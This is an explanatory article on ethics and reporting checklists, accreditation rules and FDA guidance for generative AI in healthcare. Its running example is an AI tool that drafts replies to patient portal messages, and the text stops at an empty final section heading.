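# Checklists for Generative AI in Healthcare: What They Require, How They Shape Design, and Whether They Change Outcomes

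## What is a checklist for generative AI in healthcare meant to do?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or other data. In hospitals and clinics it mostly means large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which now draft visit notes, reply to patients and advise clinicians. A checklist for generative AI in healthcare lists what people who study, buy or use such a tool must write down, set up or do. Researchers, health authorities and hospital accreditors publish these checklists, usually starting from broad values such as accountability, equity, non-maleficence (not harming patients), transparency and trust. These values can't be observed directly in software, so a checklist is meant to turn them into specific things that a person can find present or missing.

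### How a language model produces an answer

An LLM learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word. *How to bring generative AI to oncology practice* (Truhn and Kather, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about a patient with untreated prostate cancer that breaks off at "the PSA level is". (PSA is a protein whose level in the blood tends to rise with prostate cancer.) The model gives "elevated" a higher probability than "low". The software picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

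Nothing in that loop compares the sentence with the patient's chart or the medical literature. When the model lacks the relevant knowledge, it can still produce a confident, false statement, called a hallucination. Having the model search trusted documents before it answers helps, but Truhn and Kather note that hallucinations persist. The model may attribute a sentence to the wrong source or confuse two drugs with similar names.

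The same question can also get different answers, because most systems pick words at random, weighted by probability, instead of always taking the most likely one. A setting called the temperature controls how often they pick less likely words. If the model gives "elevated" a probability of 0.9 and "low" 0.1, then at temperature 1, "low" comes up one time in ten. At temperature 0.5, the software in effect squares both numbers and rescales them, so "low" comes up about one time in eighty. At temperature 0, it always picks "elevated". According to *Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy*, a low temperature may favour the most probable diagnoses and miss rarer ones, while a high temperature raises the risk of implausible diagnoses.

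A model's output often varies between runs even at temperature 0, the setting that should make it repeatable, as the AI company Thinking Machines points out in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. A commercial server handles many users' requests together, and the order in which it adds up numbers depends on what else is in the batch. Changing the order causes tiny rounding differences, which can change the word the model picks when two are nearly tied.

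*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often repeated runs of the same case lead to different clinical decisions. It ran sixteen invented cases ten times each, with identical wording, through a series of model calls that triaged the patient, ordered tests, prescribed and wrote up the case. With the main model, two runs of the same case disagreed 8.7% of the time across six yes-or-no decisions. All ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision. In a pilot, a patient whose blood tests and ECG showed signs of heart damage got a recommendation for intensive care on one run and not on the next. Runs disagreed most on whether to urge caution over a controlled drug, but the model had no criteria for that decision, so the vague question may explain some of the disagreement. Setting the temperature to 0 removed the disagreement in three of the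 four models run locally, but a model on an outside company's servers still disagreed with itself in 2.3% of comparisons.

A single test of a generative AI tool can't show how much its output varies between runs. In *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues had two small models carry out tasks in a simulated record system, five times each on identical inputs. With the larger model at temperature 0.7, 43 tasks led to at least one order, and in all 43 the orders differed between runs. In 22 of these tasks, all five runs failed the benchmark, so the scores didn't reveal the differences. These were compressed models that a hospital could run on its own hardware, and the rates don't carry over to large commercial models. But a checklist item such as "the tool was tested" means little unless it also states how many times and what the testers compared.

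### Where clinicians use it

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' organisation, surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. In its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% had at least one use for AI in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The headline figure of 81% also includes physicians who did not know which tools their practice offered. By November, more than half of physicians surveyed by Doximity, a physicians' network with a commercial interest in the subject, reported using AI daily, according to *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026).

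Four uses matter most for checklists:

- **Visit notes.** A tool records the conversation and turns it into a clinical note within minutes. In the AMA survey, 28% used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes. Physicians tend to change little: *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* gives a median of 9% of the AI's words changed, and no edits at all in 14.9% of the 960 notes with data. Those figures can't distinguish a good note from an unread one.
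- **Replies to patients.** 19% used AI to draft answers to messages, against 9% two years earlier.
- **Decision support.** Summaries of research and standards of care were the most common use, at 39%, up from 13%. Help with diagnosis stood at 17%.
- **Patient-facing chatbots.** Patients put health questions to chatbots directly, often with no clinician involved. Nearly half of the physicians said they would never want patients to use AI to interpret radiology or pathology results. A hospital's checklist has no hold over a general chatbot that a patient opens at home.

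### The principles behind the checklists

In 1979 the ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out four ethical principles that hospitals and medical schools still use. Respect for autonomy means respecting patients' capacity to hold their own views and make their own choices. Beneficence means acting to improve their welfare, and non-maleficence means not inflicting harm. Justice means distributing the benefits of healthcare fairly.

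Gorelik, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics of AI in healthcare*, sorted the ethical issues in 227 papers under these four headings and concluded that the four cover healthcare AI comprehensively. The support for that conclusion is weaker than it looks because the coders began with the four principles as their top-level categories. They placed transparency, which came up in 93 papers, under autonomy because patients can't choose freely about something they can't understand, and accountability, which came up in 45, under justice. These placements are defensible, but they don't establish who at a hospital has to act when an AI draft turns out to be wrong.

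General AI guidelines have separate headings for such matters. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 sets of guidelines from companies, governments, professional bodies and others, and found eleven principles in them. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence and responsibility (which included accountability) in 60 each, and trust in 28. The other two principles of medical ethics, beneficence and autonomy, appeared in 41 and 34.

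The guidelines agreed mostly on wording. Few defined accountability, and they variously assigned it to developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry. On transparency, some issuers wanted companies to publish source code, while others wanted them to disclose how they used data or what the system could not do. Many issuers wanted to build trust in AI, but one guideline warned against too much trust, and some issuers argued that public trust may reduce scrutiny of the companies that make AI. Jobin and colleagues concluded that the guidelines did not fully match principles to actionable requirements. Their survey predates the use of LLMs in the clinic, but checklists are meant to fill the gap it identified.

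### Three kinds of checklist

"Checklist" covers lists with quite different jobs.

| Kind | Who fills it in | When | What could show that it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting checklist | Researchers or developers | When they write up a study or document a product | A required item is missing, or readers can't work out from the document how the tool was tested |
| Governance checklist | Managers of a hospital or other organisation | Before they adopt a tool, and at later reviews | An auditor finds a policy that nobody carries out, or an error report that reached no one |
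| Action checklist | Clinicians | At the moment of care | Logs or observers show skipped steps, or staff do every step and patients come to harm as often as before |

TREGAI is a reporting checklist on which researchers record how they dealt with the ethical issues of generative AI. The surgical safety checklist is an action checklist that a team goes through in the operating room. One document can contain different kinds of items, so it often makes more sense to classify each item than the whole document.

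The last column of the table matters most, because completing a checklist of any kind does not show that it protected anyone. A developer can satisfy a reporting checklist by truthfully reporting that a tool gets one answer in ten wrong, but this does not make the tool any safer. A hospital can have an AI committee, a policy and a named officer and still send patients bad advice. An action checklist applies most directly to patient care, but a busy clinician can tick its boxes without doing the steps.

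### From a principle to a measurement

Two more steps lie between a principle and a result. A design requirement is a statement about a tool or its workflow that is specific enough to test. A control is whatever in the software or the working routine puts that requirement into effect.

To improve transparency, for example, Truhn and Kather propose that anything an AI system adds to a patient's record should carry a label with the question asked, the sources consulted, the other software used, the model version and an estimate of confidence. They argue that without this label, fixing errors becomes guesswork and responsibility becomes unclear. A hospital could enforce this design requirement with a simple control that prevents AI-written text from being filed while any field of the label is empty. To measure compliance, staff could check a hundred AI-written entries each month and count the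 complete labels. They could also time how long it takes to trace some known errors to their sources.

The number of complete labels is a process measure, which records whether a step was done. An outcome measure records what happened to patients, such as how many received a wrong dose because of an error in an AI-written entry. If nobody reads the labels, a hospital could complete all of them without changing patient outcomes.

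The chain also gives a quick way to judge a checklist item. "Is the tool transparent?" only restates the principle as a question, and two honest people could answer it differently. "Does every AI-written entry show the model version and its sources?" is a requirement that a tool can fail to meet.

### A tool that drafts replies to patients

One tool will serve as the running example from here on. Patients in the United States can write to their clinicians through online portals. Message volume grew over the past decade, jumped during the COVID-19 pandemic and stayed high, and Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI*, link the load to work outside normal hours and to burnout. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, announced a pilot of AI-drafted replies in April 2023, and many health systems have since rolled the feature out,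 according to the American Society of Nephrology's statement *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*. Afshar, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt engineering with a large language model*, describe in detail how it worked at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system:

1. A patient writes a message in the portal.
2. The software sorts the message into one of four types: a general question, a question about test results, a question about medication, or a request for paperwork such as a form for an employer.
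3. It assembles a prompt, the text that the model will work from. This holds instructions for that type of message, the message itself, items from the chart such as age, allergies and medicines, and the most recent clinical note. A fact that appears only in an older note does not reach the model.
4. The model, GPT-4 in this case, writes a draft. Epic had fixed the temperature at 1 and capped the length at 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the health system could change neither. The same message could therefore produce a different draft on another occasion.
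5. The clinician opens the message, sees the draft with it, and either starts from the draft or writes a reply from scratch. Over about eight months, 27 physicians used 17.5% of 7,605 drafts. After 17 nurses joined and staff had more training, the share rose to 35.8%.
6. A clinician who starts from the draft edits it. The researchers compared each draft with the final message, character by character, and found that 2.6% of all drafts had gone out unchanged or nearly so. That sounds negligible, but it is about 15% of the drafts that the physicians used. A thumbs-down button lets the clinician mark a poor draft.
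7. The clinician sends the reply. UW Health tells patients in general that AI may help with drafts, but does not label individual messages. Disclosure can also sit in the message itself: a draft in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* ends with a line telling the patient that software generated part of the text and that a named person reviewed and edited it.

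## What do the checklists for researchers and developers ask?

The Transparent Reporting of Ethics for Generative AI checklist (TREGAI) is a form on which researchers record where their paper discusses ten ethical principles. A team led from Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore published it in *The Lancet Digital Health* in September 2024. The form has separate rows for accountability, equity, non-maleficence, transparency and trust. Other checklists for researchers and developers put more emphasis on testing, and a few of their requirements can only be met by changing the software.

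### The review behind TREGAI

In *Generative artificial intelligence and ethical considerations in health care*, Ning, Teixayavong and colleagues (2024) first reviewed how researchers wrote about the ethics of generative AI. They searched four databases for articles published between January 2013 and July 2023, found 1,417 and kept 193. Most of these had little to do with chatbots: 98 dealt with images, 58 with structured data such as tables and heart traces, and only 41 with text. Many of the articles on images and structured data used generative AI to make synthetic patient data that protects privacy.

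Of those 41 articles, 29 discussed ethical problems that LLMs cause, and 13 of these offered no solution. Another five offered only regulations and guidelines, so 18 of the 29 gave developers nothing to build. The remaining 11 suggested measures such as keeping doctors in control of the model's output, teaching users about its limits, and adding security technology.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that non-maleficence came up as a problem in 14 of the 29 articles, equity in 11, accountability in 9, transparency in 5 and trust in 3. The low count for transparency is a little surprising, because it was the most common principle in the general AI guidelines that Jobin and colleagues collected.

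Ning and colleagues found three other gaps:

- Researchers rarely discussed the ethics of generative AI other than LLMs, although fraudsters have used image generators to add fake signs of disease to scans for insurance claims.
- They had no common reference point. Authors defined the same ethical terms differently or picked a few principles without saying why, and beneficence seldom came up.
- They wrote very little about multimodal models, which handle several kinds of data at once, such as X-rays and the reports that go with them.

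The search ended three months after Epic announced its pilot of AI-drafted replies, so it provides little evidence of how researchers discuss tools that clinicians already use every day.

### What the principles mean in TREGAI

The 2023 version defines nine principles in a healthcare context. In plainer words, five of them are:

- Accountability means spelling out who bears responsibility or legal liability, and how much of it. It also includes a duty to set up regulation that prevents harm to patients.
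- Equity means using generative AI to promote fairness in health across groups of patients, "according to some notion of fairness", and preventing or remedying systematically worse outcomes for some groups. It also covers fair access to the technology.
- Non-maleficence means preventing harm, and the risk of harm, to patients from the use of generative AI.
- Transparency means fully disclosing how developers built and evaluated the model, including its data. It also means that people can understand how the model reaches its outputs, as far as this is possible.
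- Trust covers users' confidence in the tool or its developers, evidence of how well it performs, users' willingness to adopt it, and properties of the tool such as robustness, fairness and security.

The other four are autonomy, privacy, security and integrity. Integrity here means honesty in research and education and crediting other people's work. Ning and colleagues then added a tenth, beneficence, which covers a tool's supposed benefits and their limits.

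Some of these definitions are much easier to check than others. Anyone can check whether a document names the person responsible for an error. The definition of equity doesn't specify a fairness standard, so a tool may pass by one standard and fail by another. Trust is the hardest to use because it covers both willingness to adopt the tool and the evidence for it, which can move in opposite directions. If a hospital persuaded its clinicians to accept more drafts while the drafts were getting worse, willingness would rise while the evidence weakened, and both changes would go in the same row of the form.

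### Filling in one row

The form in the 2023 version has ten rows, one for each principle, and a spare row for anything else. Each row has four cells, which cover:

1. ethical issues that arise from generative AI
2. possible solutions to those issues
3. the use of generative AI to resolve an ethical issue
4. the limitations of that use

In each cell, researchers can tick "Yes" and note where the manuscript discusses the matter, or tick "Not applicable". There is no box for "No", so a cell stays blank if the manuscript should have discussed the matter but didn't. Ning and colleagues strongly encourage researchers to justify "Not applicable" in the manuscript.

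Suppose that researchers write a paper about the tool that drafts replies to patients. The software gives the model only the most recent clinical note. If a patient's stomach ulcer appears only in an older note, the model might draft a reply suggesting ibuprofen, which can make an ulcer bleed. The researchers know about this weakness and fill in the row for non-maleficence:

| Cell | Tick | What the paper contains at that place |
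|---|---|---|
| Issues arising from generative AI | Yes: page 2 | Drafts may leave out facts that appear only in older notes, and this could harm patients |
| Possible solutions | Yes: page 9 | Clinicians should read every draft before sending it, and a later version could search older notes |
| Use of generative AI to resolve issues | Yes: page 3 | Faster replies could spare patients the harm of waiting |
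| Limitations of that use | Yes: page 10 | Clinicians may save little time if they have to correct many drafts |

The researchers have ticked all four boxes honestly, but the model still receives only the latest note, and the patient with the ulcer still gets the same draft. They could tick the same boxes whether they had found a dangerous error in one draft in ten or had never looked for errors. They could also complete the other nine rows, bringing the total to forty ticks, without changing the software.

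Only an item about the tool could catch this fault. Such an item could, for example, require researchers to test the software on patients whose relevant history appears only in older notes, and to state how many drafts conflicted with that history.

A reporting checklist can't fairly be expected to redesign a product, but Ning and colleagues wrote theirs for journals, funders, regulators and institutional review boards (the committees that approve research on people), all of which can act on what they read. A review board that sees the weakness before the study starts can insist that the model gets the older notes, but a journal's reviewer, who sees it after the study has ended, can ask for little more than another paragraph or analysis. Ning and colleagues argue that developers should deal with ethics while they build and introduce a tool, instead of repairing the damage later. By that reasoning,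 the checklist would do more good at a funder or a review board than at a journal, yet they propose making it mandatory during peer review.

They also acknowledge that "checklist ethics" is "especially notorious for undermining thorough ethical reflection", presumably because people who have ticked every box feel that they have finished thinking. To counter this, they recommend that researchers work with ethicists and that ethicists review the resulting discussion. Combining a mandatory form with that review would at least make the assessment systematic. The 2023 form has a box for authors to tick if ethicists contributed and another for the journal or funder to tick if ethicists reviewed the text.

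This reply is reasonable where a journal has ethicists who read the paper closely and raise objections, but a journal without such ethicists receives only a completed checklist.

### Checklists that ask for measurements

MI-CLAIM-GEN is a reporting checklist that requires much more detail about the software. Miao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Minimum Information about CLinical Artificial Intelligence Checklist for Generative Modeling Research*, adapted it from a 2020 checklist for AI that makes predictions. Its 23 items cover study design, data, testing, risks and reproducibility. Researchers must name every component of the system and describe how they prepared its inputs. If a paper on the drafting tool followed the checklist properly, it should disclose that the model receives only one note.

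It also requires researchers to keep the data they use to adjust the prompt separate from the data for the final test. A developer who keeps rewording the prompt until the tool does well on a hundred test messages has learned little about how it will handle new ones. Miao and colleagues want researchers to publish every prompt they tried and its results.

Researchers then tick which of three things they evaluated:

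- *Overlap accuracy* is the share of words (or other units) that match a reference answer. It can be badly misleading. "You should take the evening dose" and "You should not take the evening dose" differ by one word.
- *Semantic accuracy* is whether the meaning matches. Miao and colleagues regard human reviewers as the best judges of this, preferably several clinicians who don't know which text came from the model.
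- *Clinical utility* is the effect on clinicians' work or on patients.

The checklist doesn't require all three. Researchers could measure only word overlap, justify the choice and complete the item.

Its treatment of harm is uneven too. One item calls for error analysis or similar work to "demonstrate an absence of unreasonable risk", including a low risk of failures that nobody notices. This is hard to show, although the researchers decide what counts as unreasonable. Another item has separate boxes for discussing, identifying and mitigating bias, privacy, security and other harms. Researchers who only discuss these harms can tick the first box and move on to the next item. The lowest permitted tier for sharing code and data is to share neither.

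Another item requires a model card, a structured summary of the model's purpose, data, performance and limits. The example card describes a fictional tool for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool's score for diagnosis is 0.83 in the developer's own data and 0.68 in data from elsewhere, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A hospital that saw only the first score would expect the tool to perform much better than it probably would. The card also excludes children, pregnant women and people with weakened immune systems, and recommends that a clinician review 50 outputs a week.

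Two other reporting checklists each cover a different type of study. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) sets out 19 main items and 50 subitems. Of these, 14 items and 32 subitems apply to every study, and the rest depend on the task and research design. CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, has 12 items and 39 subitems. *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (CHART Collaborative, 2025) limits it to studies of how well chatbots summarise clinical evidence and give health advice.

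In *Reporting guidelines for studies involving generative artificial intelligence applications*, Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025) recommend TRIPOD-LLM for studies that develop a model, generate medical documents or predict outcomes, and CHART for studies of health advice. They helped to write CHART, but they admit that its scope is narrow. Both checklists could apply to the drafting tool, because a reply to a patient is a medical document that often contains advice. A third checklist, GAMER, covers the use of generative AI to write the research paper itself.

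TRIPOD-LLM and CHART are reporting guidelines that require researchers to describe what they measured and how. These descriptions help hospitals compare tools.

### Checklists that reach the tool

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US group of healthcare organisations and technology companies, wrote its checklist for teams that build or introduce a tool. CHAI's *Responsible AI Checklist (RAIC) for Health AI Initial Planning Checkpoint* (2024) sets out four checkpoints, which take place at the planning stage, before a small pilot, before full rollout, and at intervals after that. At each one, a "Reporter" answers yes/no questions and links to evidence. A "Reviewer" then judges whether the tool or team meets each criterion. The Reviewer may be an executive at the same organisation, but CHAI would prefer an outside review as well.

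CHAI's checklist gives a Reviewer, someone other than the author, a place to record a failure. One sample entry, for a tool that predicts asthma attacks in children, has the criterion that the team will compare patients' outcomes across social and demographic groups. In this example, emergency admissions fell overall and outcomes were similar across groups, except that Black patients had more emergency admissions after discharge. The Reviewer marks the criterion as partly met and asks which risk threshold the team used and why.

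That exchange could well lead to a better tool. But the criterion covers only whether the team compared the groups, and it sets no limit on how large a gap is acceptable. A more lenient Reviewer could have written "Yes" because the team had made the comparison. CHAI describes the Reviewer's findings as feedback for the team and doesn't expect every practice to be feasible yet, so a "No" need not stop a rollout. This version also doesn't prescribe roles and responsibilities.

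CHAI chose its criteria largely by survey. It kept a practice if at least half of the respondents called it "extremely important", or if participants reached that view in a second round of discussion. TRIPOD-LLM and CHART also used Delphi processes, in which experts rate proposed items over several rounds. These methods are a sensible way to find out what experts agree on, but they can't show that a tool meeting the criteria will harm fewer patients.

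GREAT PLEA is more a set of ethical principles than a checklist, though people often discuss it alongside checklists. Oniani, Hilsman and colleagues (2023), in *From Military to Healthcare*, adapted it from principles for military AI that the US Department of Defense and NATO had published. The name stands for governance, reliability, equity, accountability, traceability, privacy, lawfulness, empathy and autonomy. They justify borrowing from the military by arguing that both fields involve high stakes, quick decisions and a reliance on protocols. That resemblance is some reason to look at the military principles, but it isn't evidence that the principles made military systems safer.

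GREAT PLEA contains some of the most concrete design requirements in this group, although it is a set of principles rather than a checklist. Its governance principle requires that people be able to switch a system off without disrupting patient care. The drafting tool could easily meet this requirement, since clinicians can always write a reply from scratch. Under the traceability principle, a system should show references alongside its answers. The drafting tool could list the chart entries behind each draft, and a clinician who saw only one recent note listed might think to check the older ones. The reliability principle requires a system to be at least as safe as human decision-making alone, so someone would have to measure how safe each is. GREAT PLEA gives no procedure for checking whether a tool complies with its principles.

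FUTURE-AI is a guideline for all kinds of medical AI. Its six principles are fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. Like CHAI's checklist, it covers a tool from design to monitoring.

| Instrument | Who uses it | Stage | Size | Discussion, measurement or built feature? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREGAI | Researchers fill it in for journals, review boards, funders and regulators | Research proposal or peer review | 10 principles with 4 cells each | Discussion |
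| MI-CLAIM-GEN | Researchers | Before they submit a paper | 23 items | Mostly measurement and documentation; discussion can be enough for harms |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Researchers who develop or evaluate an LLM | When they report a study | 19 items, 50 subitems | A report of measurements |
| CHART | Researchers who evaluate chatbots that give health advice | When they report a study | 12 items, 39 subitems | A report of measurements |
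| CHAI checklist | Developers and the organisations that introduce their tools | Planning, pilot, rollout and monitoring | A separate set of yes/no criteria at each checkpoint | Evidence of good practice, including some measurements |
| GREAT PLEA | Developers, healthcare organisations and policymakers | Design through to operation | 9 principles, no form | Some built features, such as a way to switch the system off |

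### Updates and use

TRIPOD-LLM and CHART came out in 2025. Huo and colleagues describe them as living documents, to be revised as the technology changes. MI-CLAIM-GEN began as a preprint and has since been published in a journal as *The MI-CLAIM-GEN checklist for generative artificial intelligence in health* (Miao, Chen and colleagues). CHAI labelled its June 2024 checklist version 0.3 and invited organisations to stress-test it. It has since worked on guidance with the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals. TREGAI's developers keep it live online so that they can add principles and reflect new regulations, according to a question-and-answer release from Duke-NUS, which Asia Research News published as *Duke-NUS spearheads global initiative to standardise generative AI ethics assessments in healthcare* (2024).

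Researchers have begun to use several of these checklists. *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* includes a completed TRIPOD-LLM checklist that shows where the paper covers each item. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* does the same with CHART, which the researchers followed both when designing the study and when writing it up. Following the checklist during design could matter more than completing the form, because researchers can still add a missing test at that stage. In *The Application and Ethical Implication of Generative AI in Mental Health*, reviewers used MI-CLAIM-GEN to score how well other researchers had reported their work.

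There is much less evidence that researchers use TREGAI. *Advancing ethical AI in healthcare through interpretability* names it alongside TRIPOD-LLM as a standard that emphasises transparency, but no study of whether it improves the ethical discussion in research papers appears to have been published. Such a study wouldn't be hard to run. A journal could require the checklist for a random half of its submissions, then ask ethicists who don't know which papers used it to rate the discussions. To find out whether the checklist also affects the tools, the journal would need to record what the researchers changed in their software after filling it in.

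## What do health authorities, accreditors and laws require?

Health authorities and accreditors mostly ask hospitals to have policies and routines for AI, but hospitals can often decline. Medical device law binds developers, and regulators can use it to keep a product off the market, but in the United States, software that only advises clinicians can often stay outside that law. No authority in the US, UK or EU appears to have set a maximum error rate for a tool that drafts replies to patients.

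An authority can require four kinds of thing:

- a document, such as a policy or a contract
- a process that staff carry out, such as training or monitoring
- a product feature, such as encryption or an automatic log
- measured performance, meaning a test result that reaches a set level, such as fewer than one dangerous draft in a thousand

### WHO's guidance on large multimodal models

In January 2024 the World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance on large multimodal models. It contains over 40 recommendations for governments, technology companies and healthcare providers, according to Medical Laboratory Observer's *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance for large multi-modal models*. The guidance covers replying to patients' written queries, so it applies to the drafting tool.

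WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* deals separately with developing a model, providing it as a product or service, and deploying it. For the drafting tool at UW Health, OpenAI developed the model, Epic built it into the record system, and the health system deployed it. Separating the three makes sense because each party controls different things. For instance, UW Health couldn't lower the model's temperature because Epic had fixed it.

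According to the UN Innovation Network's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*, WHO gives governments the main responsibility for setting standards. WHO recommends that governments assign a regulator to assess and approve models for use in health care, and that they require independent audits once a model is in wide use. It also recommends that developers involve clinicians and patients from early in design and build models for well-defined tasks.

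WHO can't enforce its guidance. The guidance will affect a hospital only if its government passes a law or appoints a regulator. It still appears in WHO's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Health*, and no successor seems to have replaced it.

### Seven elements for US hospitals

The Joint Commission evaluates more than 23,000 healthcare organisations and programmes in the United States. In September 2025, it and CHAI released *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, which has seven elements and covers both clinical and administrative AI.

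| Element | What a hospital should do | Kind of requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and governance | Write AI policies, put someone with technical expertise in charge, and keep the board informed | Document and process |
| Privacy and transparency | Protect patients' data and, when appropriate, notify patients when AI directly affects their care | Document and process |
| Data security and use | Encrypt data, restrict access, run security checks, and limit by contract what vendors may do with data | Product feature, document and process |
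| Quality monitoring | Ask vendors how they tested a tool, then keep testing it locally | Process |
| Safety reporting | Report AI-related events confidentially to an independent organisation | Process |
| Risk and bias | Record known risks and check whether developers tested the tool on the kinds of patients the hospital treats | Document and process |
| Education and training | Train staff for their roles and explain each tool's limits | Process |

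Every element of the guidance includes a process but no required level of performance. For example, hospitals should test their tools regularly, but there is no pass mark. Two hospitals could get the same poor result and both follow the guidance, even if one kept the tool and the other dropped it.

Several items also let the hospital decide when they apply. For example, the hospital should obtain consent "where and when relevant". If a hospital decides that AI-drafted replies don't directly affect care, it could use them without telling patients.

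Under the monitoring element, hospitals should check tools that inform clinical decisions more often than tools that help with administration or documentation. The drafting tool does both kinds of work, because it helps with employer forms and answers questions about ibuprofen. If a hospital classed the whole tool as documentation, it would probably check the replies about medication too rarely. Hospitals would do better to set the schedule by type of message. The software at UW Health already sorts messages into four types, so staff could sample medication replies every week and paperwork every few months.

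Safety reports are voluntary and conceal the hospital's identity. The Joint Commission and CHAI argue that this encourages hospitals to share lessons without adding regulation that could hold back innovation. It may well lead hospitals to report errors they would otherwise withhold. But nobody can calculate an error rate from voluntary reports, because the number of unreported errors is unknown.

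In CHAI's (2025) announcement, the Joint Commission's president, Jonathan Perlin, describes the document as guidance for organisations "to self-govern with AI". Patient privacy is the main area where the guidance repeats duties that hospitals already have by law, in this case under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law.

### A certificate for the hospital

In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on this work. It covers five areas: governance; data management; reducing risk and bias; monitoring safety and performance; and transparency, education and training. Any healthcare organisation may apply, including those the Joint Commission doesn't accredit, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*.

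CHAI had published a set of playbooks a few days earlier, with suggested controls, tools and examples that hospitals can use to prepare for certification. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists their eight elements:

1. an AI policy
2. organisational structure
3. resources
4. management of each tool from selection to retirement
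5. risk and impact assessments
6. data management and use
7. management of outside suppliers
8. education, training and feedback

The Joint Commission certifies organisations and does not validate individual products. This seems reasonable, because a tool can perform much worse in a new hospital than in the developer's data, as the fictional sepsis tool in MI-CLAIM-GEN's model card did. A vendor may also update a tool after the hospital has bought it. A hospital that keeps checking its tools could catch both problems, while a one-time product certificate could soon be out of date. However, patients may take a hospital's certification as approval of its software.

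Two Joint Commission executives, William Walders and Ken Grubbs, told Healthcare Dive that they had made the certification less prescriptive to avoid excluding small hospitals. They had first considered specifying who should sit on a hospital's AI governance body. But a small hospital, where the chief operating officer may also repair the boiler and sometimes draw blood, could not supply seven experts with seven titles. The Joint Commission also asked healthcare organisations how much work the certification would involve, and changed it in response.

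Hospitals also decide which tools their governance process covers. Walders said he would leave out a washing machine with AI in it but would probably include a CT scanner. The drafting tool is a less obvious case, and a hospital that treated it as office software could leave it out.

Rules can reasonably let a small clinic decide how to organise its oversight of AI while still requiring it to collect specific evidence about safety. For example, one nurse could read 30 AI-drafted replies a month and record how many contained a dangerous error. A clinic could do this without an AI committee, and the error count would be better evidence of patient safety than a list of committee members.

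### When US law treats software as a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A law passed in 2016 excludes certain decision-support software from the definition of a device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a regulatory consultancy's transcript of the guidance, sets out four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

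1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as heart traces and continuous glucose readings.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's chart or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations, without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

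FDA's guidance is not binding, unlike the law it interprets. FDA issued one version on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January. Under FDA's interpretation, software that gives one specific answer instead of a set of options fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA now intends not to enforce the device requirements, a policy it calls "enforcement discretion". Orrick's *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026) notes that this policy covers some generative AI features, provided clinicians can understand and verify the logic and data behind them.

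Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the January guidance also gave developers of documentation tools an example they had been waiting for. Software may turn a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a proposed diagnosis for a clinician to check. The software remains under FDA oversight if it analyses the scan itself or bases the diagnosis on information that can't be traced to accepted sources.

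That last condition is hard for an LLM to meet. A clinician can check a list of treatments against the guideline it came from, but an LLM's answer may cite the wrong source or none at all. FDA recommends that developers describe the software's method, data and testing in plain language, and that the software's output flag missing or unexpected inputs. A line above each draft, such as "Based on the message, medicines, allergies and the note of 3 March only," could help meet both the second recommendation and GREAT PLEA's traceability principle.

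To meet the fourth criterion, software must be intended to let clinicians review the basis for its suggestions, but developers don't have to prove that clinicians do so. FDA expects automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, to be worse when time is short, so software for urgent decisions can't meet the criterion. For less urgent decisions, FDA says only that developers may sometimes need to test whether users can review the basis. A drafting tool could therefore stay outside device regulation because clinicians can check each draft, even if many send drafts without checking.

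Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers counts as a device under the guidance, although other FDA policies may exempt some low-risk products from enforcement. A disclaimer, such as OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT is not a medical device, doesn't change a product's status. Armoundas and Singh (2026) explain in *Total product lifecycle regulatory considerations and recommendations for generative AI-enabled medical devices*, which discusses the OpenAI example, that regulators in the US and the EU look at a product's claims and functions.

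Their rule of thumb is that software is typically a device if it produces or prioritises recommendations for a specific patient, and typically not if it summarises information for someone who can verify it. This now looks too strict for the United States, because the FDA's examples of software that is not a device include prioritised treatment options for a patient's arthritis or glaucoma, as long as the clinician can review the basis for them.

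### What FDA has cleared and what it may ask for next

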